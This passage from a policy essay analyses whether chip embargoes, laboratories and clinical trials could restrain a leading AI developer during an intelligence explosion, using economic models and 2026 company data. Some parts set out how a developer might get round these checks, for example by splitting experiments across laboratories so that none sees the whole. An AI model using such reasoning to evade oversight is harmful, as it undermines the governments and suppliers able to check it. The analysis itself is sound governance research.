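The argument so far depends on the developer's home government wanting to restrain it. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to be less confident that it would. Hegseth used the government's power to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the developer resisted.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a serious argument that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. Anyone who worries about a company gaining too much power should have some sympathy with this, because a developer that could veto military operations would have a lot of power and no voters to answer to.

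But the argument is reassuring only while the government itself remains under control. If officials and the developer's managers agreed to use its AI to keep themselves in power, they and their allies would control almost every physical check inside the country. Officials could still order Amazon to lock the developer out, or stop Nvidia from supplying it, but they would not want to. Something close to this happens in the second ending of *AI 2027*.

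Citizens would still have elections, Congress, the courts and employees who might refuse to cooperate. The courts protected Anthropic in March, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. That was quick for a court, though it could be a long time in an intelligence explosion. The courts could act because Anthropic refused the government's terms and then sued. If a developer willingly helped with mass surveillance, the people being watched would have to bring the case themselves, and they might not know the programme existed. A sympathetic developer might not be able to help them much either. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and the company could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

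Foreigners would have even less protection, since they can't vote in American elections and have few rights in American courts. Their leverage would come from Taiwan's chip factories, ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips. That leverage would matter most if Washington sided with the developer, but Washington would then also have the strongest reason to punish anyone who used it. If the leading developer were Chinese, people outside China would be in a better position. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan already withhold their best chips and machines from China, and they don't rely on Beijing to defend them.

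## How far could a developer pull ahead with the chips it already has?

A chip embargo would take months or years to do a leading developer much harm, and in that time the developer could look for ways to get more out of its existing chips. If better algorithms alone could take it far ahead, suppliers would lose much of their leverage before the embargo did much harm.

### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop. Copies of a model find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies, or copies that are better at research. These copies then find the next improvements sooner.

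The loop could also slow down because improvements get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI companies have already used up: deleting duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which of these forces is stronger and reduce the answer to one number, r. It is the number of times algorithmic quality doubles when total research effort doubles:

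quality ∝ (total research effort so far)^r

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If AI does all the research and the copies don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, successive doublings might take 6 months, 4.2 months and 3 months. With r = 0.5, they would take 6, 12 and 24 months.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind them grew. The table shows estimates that Tadepalli collects, along with the time each would imply for a 32-fold improvement (five doublings) if the first doubling took six months:

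| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range | Months for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 41 |
| Efficiency of language models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 27 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 24 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 |
| Language models, an earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 17 |

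Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. That question may matter less than the debate suggests, because even the chess estimate, which is below 1, gives a 32-fold improvement in under three and a half years with no new chips. A government worried about the next two years would care more about how quickly the first few doublings came than about whether they could continue forever.

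Nobody knows how far a developer could pull ahead with the chips it already has. One calculation of the limit implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman explains why he doubts this result in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

### More researchers or better ones

A single number for algorithmic quality wrongly treats enough copies of a weak researcher as equal to one brilliant researcher. No number of first-year students would have led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

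An intelligence explosion requires AI researchers to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, they finish their own tasks faster but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, they can take on more tasks, but the same limited computing power has to be spread across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, the compute needed for fixed tasks has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people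 could do before. The estimated return for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. The inputs are rough and the model is simple, so this isn't a 49 percent chance of an explosion. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten, and AI companies have data that could narrow that range.

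### Experiments use chips too

Tadepalli's model leaves out what may be the biggest obstacle, the compute needed for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training trial models. If a developer had a hundred times as many researchers but no new chips, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments. The added researchers would be programs, so they would use some of the chips too. The historical estimates of r also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that depended on having more chips.

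How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers. A common formula for research output from compute K and researchers L, with equal weight on each, is:

output = [½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

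Suppose a laboratory starts with an output of 1, adds researchers, and keeps its compute fixed:

| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 100 times the researchers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can't raise research output above a certain ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

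The ceiling could still be very high. It is 2 when σ is 0.5, but 512 when σ is 0.9. Whitfill and Wu's condition concerns growth that accelerates without limit, but a developer could gain a dangerous lead from a 30-fold improvement even if progress then stopped.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

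Counting compute in the ordinary way gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes an explosion look possible. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of their costs. We would expect this if chips can replace researchers fairly easily.

Counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers usually spend a larger share on something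 that has become more expensive only if they can't easily do without it.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments barely varies in their data, and they acknowledge that the result near zero could be badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate relies on somewhat better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate's model were right.

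### Davidson's case against a hard limit

In a 2025 essay, Davidson argued that a shortage of compute would probably slow an explosion only in its later stages. Economists' low estimates of σ come mostly from ordinary businesses with human workers, and they may not hold when AI researchers are far more numerous and more capable than people. Better researchers could choose more promising experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and concentrate on improvements that need little compute.

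Davidson also notes that the largest models have grown faster than the compute available for research, so developers can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could a decade ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is close to zero. It doesn't show that a hundredfold increase in researchers would help much if compute stayed fixed, because no company has tried that.

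Better algorithms also reduce the compute that any given experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that these algorithms make the largest training runs more productive by the same proportion, so a developer whose AI researchers need to test ideas at the frontier could run no more experiments than before.

Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A developer with no new chips would miss out on such gains, so past progress may overstate what it could achieve. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small. If companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do, they compare old and new methods at nearly the same scale,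 so little of the measured gain comes from growth in compute.

### What AI companies report

AI already does a lot of research work at the leading developers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) finished an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

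The agents are much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That code directly affects how many copies of a model a chip can run, so the weakness bears on efficiency, the part of the loop that Tadepalli considers most likely to fail. OpenAI's staff also complained about the agents' research judgment. They sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, though they said agents helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

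In August, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used to calculate this figure.

These numbers measure activity, and a developer could automate a lot of work without improving its models any faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for an effect on the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up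 the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that progress would have doubled on a fixed stock of chips, as it would need to under an embargo. Nobody has published a test of that situation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI describes compute as one limit on progress and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had far more compute than in 2025.

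The acceleration has come sooner than many forecasters expected. In a 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and ten people with excellent forecasting records gave 8 percent. But agents handle much shorter tasks in practice than some influential forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of task that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete by a factor of 111.

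Current evidence fits AI acting as a strong research assistant better than it fits a self-sustaining explosion in AI progress. People still choose the goals and the most important ideas, and METR found that most of the speedup came from AI helping them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### When would an embargo work?

An embargo is most likely to work if it begins before AI can do most AI research. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and compute accounts for the rest. If an embargo ended compute's contribution and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time for task length would rise from 131 days to about 285. An embargo would therefore roughly halve the pace even if algorithmic progress didn't depend on running more experiments,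 and would slow it further if it did. Starting that early would be politically difficult, because a government would have to act while the danger was only predicted and the developer's customers and investors were doing well.

Once an explosion has begun, an embargo might have little effect if σ is high. Suppose the developer's chip stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year without the embargo, and its AI makes three years of algorithmic progress in one. After six months, the developer has 63 percent of the chips it would have had, but each chip does about five times as much work as when the embargo began, so the embargo has slowed the developer only slightly.

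If σ is low, an intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute for experiments, and a chip embargo would prolong the shortage. The developer could relieve it for a while by moving chips from customer services to research. If research normally used a quarter of its compute, closing its public services would let it quadruple that share. A fourfold increase equals about eighteen months of normal growth in chips. The developer would lose most of its revenue, and customers would notice the closure.

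Developers can reassign compute quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its Astra models, and within a week the number of chips assigned to one type of training on them fell by 59 percent. Other models used about 85 percent of the freed chips. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous model might therefore redirect research without reducing it. Cutting power or locking the developer out of rented data centres would stop the AI systems that do the research.

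After a large intelligence explosion, an embargo would limit how many copies of its AI the leader could run but couldn't take away its algorithms. Suppose the leader's algorithms were 27 times as efficient as those of a laggard with the same number of chips. If the leader got no more chips and the laggard's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the laggard would need about 3.6 years to catch up through chips alone. Even that might not be enough, because many copies of a weaker model can't always do the work of a stronger one. The laggard would catch up much faster by stealing or copying the leader's algorithms.

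Suppliers would regain some leverage if the leader had used up the easy algorithmic gains, since more chips would then be its main way to grow. Each new chip would also run far more AI workers than before, so the leader would lose more by going without them. But the leader would have a much better fallback, because its existing chips could do work that would have taken a vastly larger stock before the explosion.

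## How much can AI speed up research that needs physical experiments?

A leader with far better algorithms could do an enormous amount of thinking on its existing chips, but it would still have to test any machine, material or medicine it designed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence" and expects it to be small when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

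Extra intelligence helps less when something other than thinking limits the work. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. Amodei still expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one.

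### Jones's model

An economist at the Kellogg School of Management, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a formula. Jones splits research into many tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the data. Progress depends on the share of tasks that AI does, how good AI is at them, and a number θ that measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If r is the output of each task, then:

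rate of progress ∝ [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

This is the same kind of formula as the one for compute and researchers, with θ in place of (σ − 1)/σ. Jones assumes that θ is below 0, so brilliant data analysis can't make up for sloppy experiments. When θ is −1, which matches a σ of 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean. As θ falls towards −∞, the result depends only on the worst task.

Suppose people do all the research at first. AI then becomes unlimitedly good at half the tasks and does them for almost nothing. The laboratory can move the money it saves to the other half, which doubles the output there. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all (θ → −∞), overall progress doubles. If θ is −1, progress per dollar rises fourfold:

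1 / (½ × ½ + ½ × 0) = 4

If AI takes over 90 percent of the tasks, the rest get ten times the money, and the two figures become 10 and 100.

Jones's general formula also covers AI of limited ability, and laboratories that already use machines:

speed-up = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

At the start, machines do a share γ of the tasks and take a share s of the spending. They then become λ times as productive, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they used to do. If λ grows without limit, the first term disappears and the speed-up approaches

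[ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b).

The figures of 4 and 100 are this limit with s = 0. Jones usually sets s at one third, because salaries make up about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics. That raises the limit to 225 when AI takes over 90 percent of human tasks. But it also assumes that everything in the other third of the budget becomes unlimitedly productive, including microscopes, buildings and chemicals. The last column of the table applies the same model to a laboratory where that third doesn't improve at all:

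| Human tasks AI takes over | All-human start, θ → −∞ | All-human start, θ = −1 | A third spent on equipment that improves without limit, θ = −1 | A third spent on equipment that doesn't improve, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 225 | 6.3 |

The last column is probably the most realistic for research that needs physical experiments. Even if AI did every human task perfectly and for free, this laboratory would get only 9 times as much progress per dollar. Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects superintelligence to speed up drug development and particle physics much less than pure mathematics.

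A lot depends on θ. In 2019 Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. They compared teams of people, so the estimate may not apply to teams of people and AI. Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced anything like that much faster. This example is persuasive about narrow tools, but less so about an AI that does most of a researcher's job. Jones accepts that automating a large share of tasks matters much more than being superb at a few.

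Jones also warns of a second bottleneck. If medicine improves quickly but construction doesn't, the economy will grow at closer to construction's pace. This should reassure people who fear explosive growth, but it is less reassuring about a single developer, which may need rapid progress in only one or two fields to gain a dangerous amount of power.

### From dollars to years

Jones measures progress per dollar, and in the model doubling a laboratory's budget doubles its progress. But more money doesn't make cells grow faster. If the developer can't speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them, the gains at θ = −1 fall from 4 to 2 and from 100 to 10. Counting time directly helps show how soon a rich developer could have a result.

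Take a ten-year project with 3 years of thinking, 4 years of laboratory work and 3 years of unavoidable waiting, perhaps for animals to age or a material to corrode. Suppose AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast, and can't change the waiting:

3/100 + 4/25 + 3 ≈ 3.2 years

| Speed of thinking | Speed of laboratory work | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
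| As today | As today | 10 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 6.5 years |
| 100 times | As today | 7.0 years |
| 100 times | 2 times | 5.0 years |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.2 years |

In this example, research is slower with a brilliant AI and ordinary laboratories than with an AI that only doubles the speed of both the thinking and the lab work. Once everything else is fast, nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments, so making the AI a thousand times smarter would save about another ten days.

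The factors of 100 and 25 come from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work that AI can speed up, and 3 months of waiting. It shrinks to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. The ten-year project above speeds up only about threefold, almost entirely because waiting makes up 30 percent of its original length, compared with 8 percent in the paper's example. Neither multiple should be taken as the speed-up for biology in general.

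Hebenstreit and colleagues based their factors on a search of five years of literature, up to March 2025, for studies that measured how much AI or automation sped up a research task. They found 20 figures in 16 publications. The figures fell into two groups, one below 3 times and the other far above it, with little in between. They took 2 times as a fair estimate of how much current AI can speed up a whole project. Their factors of 100 and 25 represent future AI that needs little or no supervision, and are towards the cautious end of the upper group.

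That group is fairly weak evidence. One of its figures compares an AI that wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes with human editors who needed 10 to 40 hours. Others come from companies describing their own products. Researchers are also more likely to publish a spectacular speed-up than a disappointing one, as Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge.

They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the speedup factors to projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. All seven who gave an answer about designing experiments thought a 100-fold speedup was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for running experiments. The researchers found big gains more plausible for paperwork, such as ethics approvals and writing up results. One said that "the blood sampling of 200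 individuals simply takes a definite time".

Eight people is a tiny sample, and scientists may underrate a technology that could replace them. But their doubts about laboratory work matter much more than their doubts about thinking. In the ten-year project, cutting the laboratory speed-up from 25 times to 2 times adds almost two years, while cutting the thinking speed-up from 100 times to 10 times adds about three months.

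The experts worried most that the scientific community would struggle to absorb so much new work, and all eight rated this as at least a moderate limit. A private developer could mostly ignore this limit, because it wouldn't have to persuade other scientists that it was right or wait the 199 days that a preprint takes, on average, to appear in a journal. It would only need its own AI to interpret the results. So a secretive leader might move faster than these estimates, which are for ordinary academic science.

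### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection that such laboratories could discover materials and molecules 10 to 100 times as fast. Robots account for a factor of only 2, and working day and night for another factor of 2 to 3. Choosing experiments more cleverly gives a factor of 5 to 20, and speeding up the chemical processes themselves could give a factor of up to 100.

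Measured speedups vary widely. One system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person working by hand, partly because it handled 16 samples at once. Another made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. A protein-engineering project took six months, when people would have needed six to twelve. Its designers thought it could take one or two weeks if the machines never had to stop, but in practice the work had to wait for deliveries.

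A company that runs a cloud laboratory, which customers operate over the internet, claims to produce publishable data 90 times as fast as usual, in a day instead of three months. But by its own figures, its customers get from the start of a project to publication only twice as fast, in one year instead of two. Even if the company overstates both speedups, the gap between them is what we would expect from Jones's model.

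Newer automated laboratories do more kinds of work but still need looking after. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports on robots and AI that work around the clock on everything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though, as the title suggests, people still have to deal with the faults. Hebenstreit and colleagues found that people who use cloud laboratories complain that problems are hard to fix from a distance and that the machines cope badly with exploratory research that keeps changing direction.

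AI has also produced ideas that worked in the laboratory. Experiments have supported hypotheses proposed by Google's AI Co-Scientist in three areas of biomedicine. But the list of AI discoveries that experiments have confirmed "remains short", according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

### What scientists report

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of how more than 600 scientists use AI, suggests that this has begun. The scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time checking AI's output. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is like getting 16 percent more done.

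The survey covers how scientists used AI in 2026, so it is only weak evidence of how fast a laboratory could run if AI controlled all of it. The scientists also estimated their own savings, which people often do badly. Still, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) draws the same conclusion from the survey. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, says the biggest question for science funders is how to check the large number of ideas that AI will produce.

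Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists hardly used Claude for the 20% of research tasks least suited to AI, which include most of the physical ones. In Anthropic's economic model, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output could rise 15- or 16-fold. Both figures are scenarios for fields that do little laboratory work.

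Mathematicians and computer scientists have another advantage, since a computer can check many of their results automatically. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that other sciences will speed up only as they find cheaper ways to check their own results. The leader could therefore get far ahead in algorithms and mathematics while its work on drugs or batteries still moved at close to the pace of laboratory experiments.

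### Could thinking replace experiments?

All these estimates largely take the number of experiments as given, but a much smarter researcher might need fewer. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the best case for this. It accepts that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, but argues that such a thinker would notice that waiting was the bottleneck and work on shortening the wait.

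An AI can reduce the time it spends waiting for physical experiments in several ways. Sometimes it can work out the answer from existing data. It can replace a slow test with a quick one, or with many unreliable quick ones that together give a reliable answer. It can also run several tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. If it hires a biology laboratory, it can order one engineered bacterium that makes many drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. Or it can skip the tests and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers already do some of this when they design space probes. Because they can't launch probes often, they think very hard beforehand and include as many instruments as they can.

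Einstein's general relativity is the main example of thought getting ahead of experiment. It wasn't tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, about three and a half years after he completed it, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The example is about as favourable as anyone could pick, because gravity follows a simple law and astronomers had been measuring Mercury for a very long time. Plenty of other elegant theories turned out to be wrong, and people rarely cite those. A cell has thousands of interacting parts, many of them never measured, so the protein-folding model AlphaFold is a better guide to biology. It made many slow experiments unnecessary, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and Jones notes that it hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much.

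The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This suggests that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But the project still took 13 years because scientists first had to develop the methods. An AI might have found those methods much sooner, but it would still have had to build the machines and make them work.

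Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as a gene-editing technique, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Amodei infers that there may be hundreds of such discoveries that somebody clever enough could already make.

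Running many projects in parallel is a good reason to expect more discoveries, but not necessarily faster ones. A developer that ran a thousand three-year projects at once would learn a huge amount, but it would have no results for the first three years. For a government worried about how soon a leading developer could escape its control, the time to the first useful result matters more than the number of results.

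Running experiments in parallel can shorten a single project too, at a price. Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consist of six experiments of six months each, and each depends on the result of the one before. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, a developer could prepare for all of them and run everything at once. That would take

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 experiments

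instead of 6, and with enough laboratories the whole project would take about eight months. With ten possible outcomes each time, the developer would need 111,111 experiments. Better theory helps a great deal here, because an AI that could rule out eight of the ten outcomes in advance would be back to 63. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out improvements like this, so their 3.6 months may be too pessimistic about very advanced AI.

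Whether thinking can replace experiments depends on the field. In electronics and mechanics, where the theory is good, engineers already do much of their testing in simulation. Small experiments are often quick too. Bacteria grow in days, and one automated laboratory cut the time to bake a ceramic sample from several hours to ten minutes. Animal studies take months or longer, and trials in people can take years. A developer that wanted robots or better batteries would face far fewer unavoidable delays than one that wanted a drug against ageing. The slowness of biology is therefore an unreliable check, since a leader could gain a lot of power without biological research.

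### Who owns the laboratories, and could they refuse?

Universities, drug companies, governments and contract research firms own most of the world's laboratories. AI developers own very few, although Anthropic has a life-science research programme. According to R&D World, Anthropic did not say what it would do with any promising candidates the programme finds.

Laboratories could seriously harm a leader's plans if they all refused to work for it. In the ten-year project, access to the fastest automated laboratories cuts the total from 7.0 years to 3.2, and with no laboratory the project never finishes. But a joint refusal is hard to imagine, because ordinary laboratories are more like electricity suppliers than like TSMC: there are thousands of them in many countries. Those that agreed to work for the developer might also get early access to the best AI, which their own scientists would badly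 want.

Laboratories that refused a developer's orders would often not know what they were refusing. A laboratory asked to test 500 compounds can see the compounds but not the purpose, and a developer could divide a project among ten laboratories so that none saw the whole. If enough laboratories refused, the developer could buy one. A company with Anthropic's $70.7 billion in payments due within a year could presumably afford it, though it would also need staff, supplies and some time to get everything working.

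The developer's best methods for saving time would increase this dependence. Running 63 experiments at once takes 63 times the laboratory capacity of running them one at a time, and a leading developer doing that in many fields could use up much of the world's automated equipment. Its orders would become easier to notice, and the owners of the equipment could charge more. Influencing the developer's conduct would probably require governments, since they license work with dangerous germs, set the rules for animal experiments and could order laboratories to report or reject certain customers. They would still have to get other countries to do the same.

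A developer that wanted to make its own advanced chips would have to run experiments on a working production line, and TSMC, Samsung and a few other companies own nearly all of these. A wafer takes roughly five months to go through the whole process, so even a brilliant AI could complete only two or three full experiments in sequence each year, although it could test individual steps much sooner. The companies also have a strong commercial reason to refuse access, because they would know the experiments were meant to help a customer replace them.

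## Do clinical trials restrain a powerful AI developer?

A developer that designs a better battery can start using it once laboratory tests show it works. A new drug also has to pass trials in people, and a government can refuse to allow the trials or the drug's sale.

### What a drug must pass

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes both decisions. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes three phases of trials:

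| Phase | Who takes part | Typical length | What it tests | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether it works, and rarer side effects | 25–30% |

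Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 6 percent of the drugs that enter trials succeed. Other estimates are a little higher, such as the 7.9 percent in OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026).

The whole process took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Only part of that time goes on waiting for patients to get better or worse:

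| What takes the time | Main cause | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for benefits and side effects | Biology | 16 weeks in one psoriasis trial, 3 to 5 years for bone fractures |
| Recruiting patients | Logistics | About 16 months |
| Gaps between trials | Company decisions and preparation | About 17 months in total in 2024 |
| Permission to start trials | Regulation | Up to 30 days |
| Review of the finished evidence | Regulation | About 10 months |

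The figure for gaps comes from IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). The next edition, IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), found that the gaps had grown by three months. The FDA has shortened its review from 26.6 months in 1992, so review now accounts for less than a tenth of the ten years. But the FDA also decides how much evidence a company must collect, so regulation accounts for some of the time spent recruiting and watching patients.

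### Would better drugs mean shorter trials?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well needs less evidence. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast".

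In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, an essay for Asimov Press, Teslo replies that a drug more likely to succeed does not necessarily need a shorter trial. For osteoporosis, which weakens bones, tests on rats are so good at predicting which drugs will work that 84 percent of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. But those trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people and take three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them.

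A simple calculation helps to test both arguments. To compare two drugs, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of patients who recover on each drug. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of finding one that isn't there. If 14 percent recover on the old drug, the trial needs:

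| Share who recover on the new drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 19% | 862 |
| 24% | 238 |
| 35% | 62 |
| 60% | 14 |

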